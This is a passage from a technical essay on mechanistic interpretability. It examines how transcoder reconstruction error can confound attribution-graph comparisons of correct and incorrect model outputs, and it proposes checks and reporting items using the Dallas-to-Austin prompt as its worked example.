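and write that a high value indicates a computation driven by "opaque heuristics rather than interpretable algorithmic steps". But the ratio also depends on the transcoder. On the "telephone" prompt, for example, errors had far more influence with per-layer transcoders than with a CLT, although the model and its computation were the same. A large $\eta$ shows that this transcoder captured little of the computation, which could still be an orderly algorithm.

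### Differences in the prompts themselves

Correct and incorrect steps may also differ in length, position and wording, any of which could affect the graph. Under the code study's labeling instructions, every line after the first violation of the task also counted as wrong, so wrong lines tend to come later in a program, where the prompt is longer and contains more active features. The total number of active features, which is one of the classifier's inputs, differed between the groups by about half a standard deviation. A longer prompt could produce this difference even if the model computed every line in the same way.

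He and colleagues' classifier improved on longer programs, from an AUROC of about 80% to nearly 92%, which they attribute to richer internal activity. Another possible explanation is that longer programs have a wider range of line positions, which could make early lines easier to separate from late ones. Comparing correct and incorrect lines at the same position would test whether this contributes to the improvement.

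In the reasoning study, prompt length matters more because graph size is limited. The transcoders keep up to 128 features active in each of 32 layers, or up to 4,096 per token, and the whole graph can include at most 4,096. A step at the end of a long solution therefore has far more active features than its graph can include, and the influence of the omitted features can add to the apparent error.

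Two of the study's results limit how much these differences could explain. The graph classifier still outperformed the other methods on arithmetic problems with the same number of operators, so problem size can't account for all of its lead. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the experiment with graphs taken just before each step, when the model had not yet written the mistake, and the AUROC on arithmetic was still 86.0%. A classifier that only detected the transcoder's poor reconstruction of false statements such as "14+7=98" should have failed on these graphs.

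They also trained their transcoders further on chat data, which changed the AUROC by at most two percentage points on each task. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on an obvious mismatch between ordinary text and chat text. But it is weak evidence about the error share, because the paper gives no reconstruction figures for the two groups before or after the extra training.

### What the interventions establish

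All three studies also intervened on the models, which provides evidence that comparing graphs can't. Given the expression (7*((5+9)+7)), Llama correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. Zhao and colleagues found a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer and set it to zero. The model then added 14 and 7 and reached the right answer, 147. On another expression, they corrected the answer by amplifying a multiplication feature. He and colleagues suppressed a feature they associate with "greedy matching", and Gemma then wrote the correct update `high = mid - 1` in a binary search instead of `high = mid`.

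These results are evidence that the chosen features affected the answers, whatever the error shares were. They don't show that incorrect steps in general have a different graph structure, because each result comes from changing one feature in a single case. A multiplication feature in the last layer might simply promote the word "Multiply" at the start of the next step. Suppressing it could then make the model write "Add" without repairing any earlier fault in its reasoning.

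The retrieval study's intervention was tested on many more prompts. In the lower layers, Guo and colleagues multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved documents. In higher layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the generated text. On 667 questions whose documents mixed relevant and irrelevant passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 correct answers.

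The intervention changes the model's own attention and uses no transcoder, so reconstruction errors can't have produced the gain. The gain is good evidence that paying more attention to the question helps, but the researchers don't report a control, such as applying the same rescaling to other groups of tokens. The intervention also doesn't test their claims about path length and fragmentation, since more attention to the question could help even if the model's correct and incorrect answers used equally deep computations.

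### Checking whether the replacement works equally well

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explicitly identified the confound in a comparison between models. The AI systems they studied extract facts from conversations (Write), decide whether to add, change or delete stored facts (Manage), and answer questions from the stored facts (Read). They traced all three operations in Qwen-3 models of four sizes. They then removed the ten features that recurred most often in each operation's graphs and compared the effect with that of removing random features from the same layers.

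In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), removing the Manage features lowered the probability of the model's chosen token by 26 percentage points more than removing random features did. For Write and Read, the differences were about one point or less and could have been due to chance. Clear effects for both appeared only in the 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers conclude that models can select what to do with a memory at sizes too small for them to reliably extract or use its content.

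The smallest and largest models had a different type of transcoder from the two in between, so the missing Write and Read circuits could have been the result of poor reconstruction. To check this, Mao and colleagues compared each replacement model's output with the original's on 50 prompts per operation, or 150 per model:

| Model | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
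| 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

The replacement for the smallest model disagreed with the original on only two of the 150 prompts, and the researchers conclude that reconstruction quality can't explain the missing circuits. The table averages over the three operations, but agreement on each must have been at least 96%.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the researchers had switched off the error terms, which the description of the check leaves out. If they had, the features alone could reproduce nearly every output, and the conclusion is well supported. If the error terms were left on, the outputs would match by construction apart from rounding, and the check would provide almost no evidence about the features. The agreement is surprisingly high for a replacement without error terms, given that the best replacement for Ameisen and colleagues'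 18-layer model matched its outputs only half the time. However, that test used only uncertain predictions, and the memory prompts may have had more predictable answers.

Reporting the error share for each operation would help answer this question. If errors carried much more of the influence for Write than for Manage, removing ten Write features might have little effect even if the model had a Write circuit. In Gemma-3, a different model family with its own set of transcoders, Manage again showed a clear effect in the smallest model tested, while Write and Read showed much smaller ones. This makes a fault in one set of transcoders a less likely explanation for the pattern.

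### Measuring ordinary variation with control prompts

Two prompts that the model handles in the same way rarely produce identical graphs. Different features may be active, and a small change in influence can move a node across the pruning threshold. Before researchers interpret a difference between groups, they need to know how large a difference to expect when nothing relevant has changed.

Friedman and Song's experiment on edited facts shows how much this can matter. When they compared graphs from before and after an edit, 94.4% of nodes counted as newly appeared. They then measured how much the graphs changed on unrelated prompts, which the edit should not affect, and subtracted that amount as a floor. This left only 14.0% of the graph on the gained side, so most of the apparent change was no larger than the change on unrelated prompts.

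However, the floor doesn't fully correct for reconstruction error. The edit raised the error share on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed it on the neighborhood prompts. If the unrelated prompts behaved like the neighborhood prompts, the floor measures how much graphs vary when the error share stays about the same. Some of the remaining 14.0% could therefore come from the increased error share on prompts about the edited fact.

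As a control, researchers comparing correct and incorrect answers could sort the correct ones by error share and measure how much path length and density differ between the well and badly reconstructed ones. If correct answers with an error share of 0.6 also have short, fragmented graphs, the same pattern among incorrect answers is poor evidence of faulty reasoning.

### Adjusting for the error share

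The simplest adjustment is to compare prompts with similar error shares. Suppose that the longest path averages 5.0 edges for correct answers and 4.2 for incorrect ones, and that the researchers then divide the prompts into two sets:

| Error share | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Average longest path in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 40% | 5.4 |
| High | 20% | 60% | 3.4 |

Among prompts with a similar error share, paths are equally long for correct and incorrect answers. The whole difference between 5.0 and 4.2 arises because the incorrect group has more badly reconstructed prompts.

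Matching works best when there are many prompts to choose from. The arithmetic data of Zhao and colleagues contain roughly 80 correct steps for each incorrect one, so researchers should often be able to match an incorrect step with a correct one that has a similar error share, length and number of operators.

With fewer prompts, researchers can include the error share as a covariate in a regression, for example

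$$\log\frac{P(\text{incorrect})}{1 - P(\text{incorrect})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m + \beta_2 e + \beta_3 n$$

where $m$ is a graph measure such as density, $e$ is the error share of the unpruned graph and $n$ is the prompt's length. If $\beta_1$ falls close to zero when $e$ enters the equation, density has little to add to what the error share already predicts.

Adjusting path length for the error share would also remove part of a real difference in depth. One minus completeness is a better covariate for path length because it measures the average error per step.

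No adjustment can establish that the model computed both groups in the same way. A model may make a mistake because it does something unusual that the transcoder has no features for, much as the transcoder in Friedman and Song's experiment had none for the edited fact. The large error share would then result from a real difference in the computation, and matching on error share would hide that difference. If a difference disappears after matching, these graphs can't show it reliably, but the model may still compute the two groups differently.

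Another test is to train the classifier on the error share alone. This would be easy in the reasoning and code studies, where error influence is already an input. If this classifier predicted incorrect arithmetic steps with an AUROC of 90%, the other graph measures would add little to the reported 92.5%. If it scored close to 50%, the error share alone could not explain the result. A classifier that relied on the error share could still help find mistakes, but it would not support claims about how the model's reasoning fails.

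Researchers can confirm a difference most directly by testing it in the original model, without a transcoder. For example, if correct answers to retrieval questions depend more on the middle layers than incorrect answers do, replacing the MLP outputs in layers 8 to 18 with their averages over many prompts should lower the probability of the model's answer more when that answer is correct. They would need to match the two groups on the model's initial confidence, since an uncertain answer is easier to disturb. They could also replace the outputs in an equal number of other layers to check that the middle layers matter more.

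## What should be checked and reported before a traced mechanism is relied on?

Most checks on a traced mechanism take little work once the graph exists, and a bad result on a quick check can make a slower one unnecessary. It therefore makes sense to start with checks that use only the saved graph, then run the model with its errors or features changed, and test paraphrases of the prompt last.

### Eight checks in order

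| Check | Cost | Result that should stop or narrow the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the output token, the alternative to compare it with, and the claim | A few minutes of writing | The claim includes something the graph can't show, such as why a head attended to a word |
| 2. Calculate both scores before and after pruning | One graph and a short calculation | Pruning adds most of the error, so the researcher should restore nodes first |
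| 3. Add up the error by token and layer | A calculation on the saved graph | Most of the error is at the tokens the claim is about |
| 4. Inspect the error inputs to every node the claim names | A calculation on the saved graph | A node would be active even without the source that the claim gives for it |
| 5. Compare the error share with that of similar prompts | One graph per prompt | The share is far above that of similar prompts |
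| 6. Remove or exchange the errors | A few dozen runs of the model | Exchanged errors move the output towards the other prompt's answer |
| 7. Test a knock-on effect, with controls | Dozens to hundreds of runs | Control features do as well, or the later feature doesn't respond |
| 8. Repeat on paraphrases | Checks 2–7 for each one | The effect appears only with the original wording |

A bad result doesn't show that the mechanism is wrong. For example, if a large error feeds the first feature on a path, the researcher can still make a claim about the later steps.

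Tracing a small model takes little computing. According to its PyPI page, *circuit-tracer* can trace Gemma-2-2B on a free Colab GPU with 15 GB of memory. Birardi and Paulo needed 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a single L4, a modest data-center GPU, including the time to group features automatically. They cite an estimate that an experienced person takes about two hours to read one graph by hand. At up to 24 minutes each, twenty comparison graphs would take at most eight hours of GPU time, and nobody has to read them because the comparison uses only their scores.

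Interventions need a lot of compute only when run in bulk. Swaps between 2,450 pairs of states took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or a little over three GPU-minutes per pair, including the variants and controls.

Training a better transcoder takes far more compute than any of the checks. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100 hours for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma-2-2B, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on Gemma-2-9B. Most people who find a large error will therefore have to narrow the claim or try another existing transcoder. For Gemma-2-2B, *circuit-tracer* lists a set of per-layer transcoders and two CLTs, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features. A path that appears with all three is less likely to be an artifact of one of them.

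### The Dallas prompt

The prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" makes a good example because the answer seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Birardi and Paulo also published scores and interventions for it, though these don't cover every check.

Suppose the claim is that "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which activate features for saying "Austin". Gemma gives "Austin" a probability of only 30%, so the researcher should make it the only target, which *circuit-tracer* allows. "Houston" is a useful alternative to compare with, because a model could activate the Texas features and still output the wrong city.

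For this prompt, the unexplained share is 47% with automatic grouping and 70% with grouping by hand, but both figures count everything outside the groups as error. Birardi and Paulo don't give the error share of the unpruned graph. If it were 25%, for example, pruning and grouping would add 22 points with automatic grouping and 45 by hand. Most of what the hand-made diagram leaves out would then be features that someone could add back, and a reader who saw only the 70% would attribute too much of the error to the transcoder.

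They don't break the error down by token and layer either. Errors at "Dallas" would cast doubt on the step from Dallas to Texas, while errors at the final "is" would cast more doubt on the choice of Austin.

The edges into each named feature allow a more exact check. Suppose a Texas feature is active when its input exceeds 1, and it receives 3 from Dallas features, 1.5 from error nodes and 0.5 from everything else. Without the errors, its activation would fall from 5 to 3.5, so they aren't essential. Without the Dallas features, it would also stay active, at 2. The researcher can therefore say that "Dallas" supplies most of this feature's input, but not that the feature needs "Dallas" to be active.

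Across 82 graphs of similar prompts from their four domains, Birardi and Paulo report a mean replacement score of 0.69 and a mean completeness of 0.89, compared with 0.53 and 0.83 for the Dallas prompt. Dallas therefore seems to be a below-average case, although it is the best known. The comparison may not be exact, because the Dallas graph kept 1,182 features before grouping, while the graphs in the large experiments typically kept 200 to 700.

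No removal test has been published for this prompt. If the replacement model answered "Houston" with the errors removed, the features might still account for the step to Texas, but the errors would have helped to select the capital. In that case, researchers should claim to have traced the mechanism only as far as Texas.

### What the Dallas interventions support

Birardi and Paulo tested the Dallas features by intervention. They ran prompts about cities in the 49 other states, suppressed features from each prompt's own graph, amplified features from the Dallas graph, and checked whether the model then named Austin.

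| Features amplified | Average number per attempt | States with at least one success | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 96.5 | 40 of 49 | 30.1% |
| Groups made by hand | 4.0 | 38 of 49 | 26.2% |
| 100 most influential | 100 | 6 of 49 | 12.2% |
| 21 most influential | 21 | 3 of 49 | 6.1% |
| Hand-made groups with shuffled labels | 3.4 | 0 of 49 | 0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the labeled groups had seven attempts per state, one for each combination of city, state and capital features, while the most influential features had only one. In that column, the labeled groups did a little over twice as well as the 100 most influential features, rather than more than six times as well. The shuffled groups test the labels most directly, but on average they had less than a third of the influence of the correctly labeled groups.

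In an earlier version of this control, the influential features inherited the automatic labels and could use all seven combinations. The top 21, 100 and 200 features then succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of states, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% in the corrected version. The correction removed both the labels and the extra attempts, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Testing seven random subsets of the influential features would separate the two effects.

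These swaps show that features from the Dallas graph can make the model say "Austin", but they don't show that "Dallas" normally has this effect by way of Texas. Swapping one group of features at a time across all 2,450 pairs of states is more relevant to that question. Swapping only the state features produced the new capital in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 19.8% for only the capital features and 8.3% for only the city features.

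If the city features activate the state features, which select the capital, a new city should often have been enough to change the capital. Much of the city's effect may take another route, or the standard strength of 20 may have been wrong for these features. A more direct test would suppress the Dallas features on the original prompt and measure the effect on the "Austin" logit.

It is also unclear whether the path still appears when the prompt is reworded. Birardi and Paulo report that, for state capitals, graphs from different phrasings share 46.5% of the features that occur in either graph. But the figure probably compares prompts about different states, because they list 1,225 pairs of graphs, which is exactly the number of pairs among 50 states. A researcher would still have to test a paraphrase such as "Dallas is in a state whose capital is".

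Their comparison of the Dallas prompt with one about Oakland raises doubt about the feature labels. Of the features in both graphs, 29 had a different label in each, and 15 of these were labeled "say Austin" in one and "say Sacramento" in the other. A feature with both labels probably represents something more general, such as "say a capital", so it shouldn't be described as specific to Austin in the claim about the Dallas prompt.

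### Is there a minimum score?

Ameisen and colleagues don't propose a minimum for the graph scores, which they don't regard as "fundamental quantities to be optimized". They also call their pruning thresholds arbitrary. Birardi and Paulo report scores without setting a minimum, as do Draye and colleagues.

A fixed minimum, set in advance, would prevent researchers from deciding that a large error is acceptable because the graph is attractive. It would also let someone with thousands of graphs sort them without reading each one.

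The same minimum replacement score would mean different things for different graphs. With a minimum of 0.5 on the "telephone" prompt, the CLT graph would pass and the per-layer graph would fail, mostly because the per-layer paths are longer. On the Dallas prompt, the automatic grouping would pass at 0.53 and the hand-made one would fail at 0.30. Yet the hand-made groups did almost as well in the swaps, with far fewer features. The swaps don't measure how complete a graph is, but they show that a graph with a low score can still have useful labels.

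Older work on circuits had a similar problem with a different score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* reexamined a circuit that chooses the correct name from two in a sentence. Averaging the ratio for each prompt gave a substantially different faithfulness score from the original formula, and prompts with the names in one order scored systematically higher than prompts with them in the other order. Whether the circuit passed a set threshold would therefore have depended on choices that have little to do with the circuit.

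A defensible cut-off would have to come from data on which graphs later pass a test. Birardi and Paulo did something like this for the strength of their interventions. In 30 observations, no swap succeeded when the KL divergence between the normal and altered outputs was 12 or more. Only 7 of the 19 observations below 12 were successes, so the cut-off could help rule out swaps that would fail but couldn't identify those that would succeed. The evidence is also limited, because the 30 observations appear to be ten swaps at three strengths each.

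Birardi and Paulo have released their graphs and swap results, so someone could also check whether prompts with larger error shares fail more often. A comparison between domains suggests they might, since the questions about paintings had the highest rate of error nodes, at 17%, and the fewest successful swaps. But Birardi and Paulo offer two other explanations: painters' first names have many other associations, and the groups for the painter and the first name overlap. A count of error nodes also doesn't measure their influence.

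Until such a calibration exists, a fixed cut-off is useful mainly for flagging prompts within one project that uses the same model, transcoder and target rule throughout. For example, a researcher could decide in advance to flag the 10% of prompts with the largest error shares. For a specific claim, where the errors enter the path matters more than how large they are. A large error share may be harmless if it enters through features the claim doesn't mention, but a small one can be serious if it feeds the only feature that distinguishes Austin from Houston.

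Judging errors by where they occur leaves more room for wishful thinking, but a researcher can limit this by writing down a rule before looking at the graph. For example, the rule could be to drop any step where error nodes supply more of a feature's input than its named source does. This is still a threshold, but it applies to the step the claim is about.

### Wording the claim

The evidence from the eight checks supports claims of different strength. For the Dallas prompt, they could read as follows:

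- *The graph suggests a path.* "In a graph for this prompt, a path leads from 'Dallas' through features labeled Texas to 'Austin'. The features in the diagram carry 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output." This needs only the checks on the graph itself. The percentage belongs in the claim because it tells readers how much the diagram leaves out.
- *The path is supported on this prompt.* "Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and lowered 'Austin' relative to 'Houston' by about the predicted amount. Matched control features had a much smaller effect." This also needs the removal test and the knock-on intervention. The published results don't yet support this wording, because the swaps tested something else.
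- *The mechanism holds across a stated family of prompts.* "On prompts of the form 'the capital of the state containing X is', the city activates features for its state, and these select the capital." This needs the same intervention on many cities, with one fixed procedure, a success rate and a list of exceptions. Extending the claim to other wordings would require paraphrases too.

Birardi and Paulo have evidence about a whole family of prompts. With one fixed combination, swapping the state and capital features produced the new capital in 43.6% of the 2,450 pairs. The method rarely worked when the new state was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, perhaps because the model seldom outputs their capitals even without intervention. These results are good evidence that the features carry information about states and capitals, but they don't establish the order of the steps. Birardi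 and Paulo say their method doesn't identify the full mechanism.

The success rate should be reported with a control and the scoring rule. For state capitals, the reported success rate was 4.6% of pairs for single random sets of features, but only 0.7% for the best of three sets after a search for a better strength. The best of three can't do worse than the average of the three, so the two figures presumably come from different scoring rules. Both are far below 43.6%, but the discrepancy would matter for a smaller effect.

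### What to report

Current tools provide most of the necessary data. *circuit-tracer* can save the raw graph before pruning and set features to chosen values. The command-line options on its PyPI page don't include a breakdown of the error by token or layer, so the researcher has to calculate it from the saved graph. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, gives replacement and completeness scores for a group of selected nodes and lets users steer Gemma-2-2B without writing code. Draye and colleagues' library has an interface for grouping features and intervening on the groups.

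Papers usually report less than the tools provide. Draye and colleagues give overall scores for their CLTs and a replacement score for one example prompt. Birardi and Paulo are unusually thorough about interventions and controls but say little about the errors. The third column of this table lists what they published for the Dallas prompt. A researcher can replace that column's entries with those for a new prompt.

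| Item | What to enter | Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, including any finetuning | Gemma-2-2B in some places, its instruction-tuned version in others |
| Transcoder | Type, size and the model version it was trained on | CLT with about 2.5 million features |
| Target | Token, probability and alternative | "Austin", 30%; compared with other state capitals |
| Error share, unpruned | One minus the replacement score | Not reported |
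| Unexplained share after pruning and grouping | Same calculation, counting removed nodes as error | 47% (automatic), 70% (by hand) |
| Location of the error | Largest tokens and layers | Not reported |
| Error input to named nodes | Share for each node, with signs | Not reported |
| Similar prompts | Number, average and spread | 82 graphs, average unexplained share 31%; no spread |
| Removal test | Change in the answer and KL divergence | Not reported |
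| Intervention | Features, layers, strength, predicted and measured effect | "Austin" produced for 40 of 49 other states, using the best of seven combinations |
| Controls | How chosen, number of attempts and result | 100 most influential features: 6 of 49, one combination |
| Paraphrases | Number tried and number that agreed | Unclear |

The report should give the model's version, because a mismatch between the model and the transcoder can raise the error share. For example, a *circuit-tracer* demonstration runs the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with transcoders made for the base model. The report should also give the library's version. Version 0.5.0 on PyPI came from a copy of the code kept by the user Caerii, but the citation on the same page points to a different repository.
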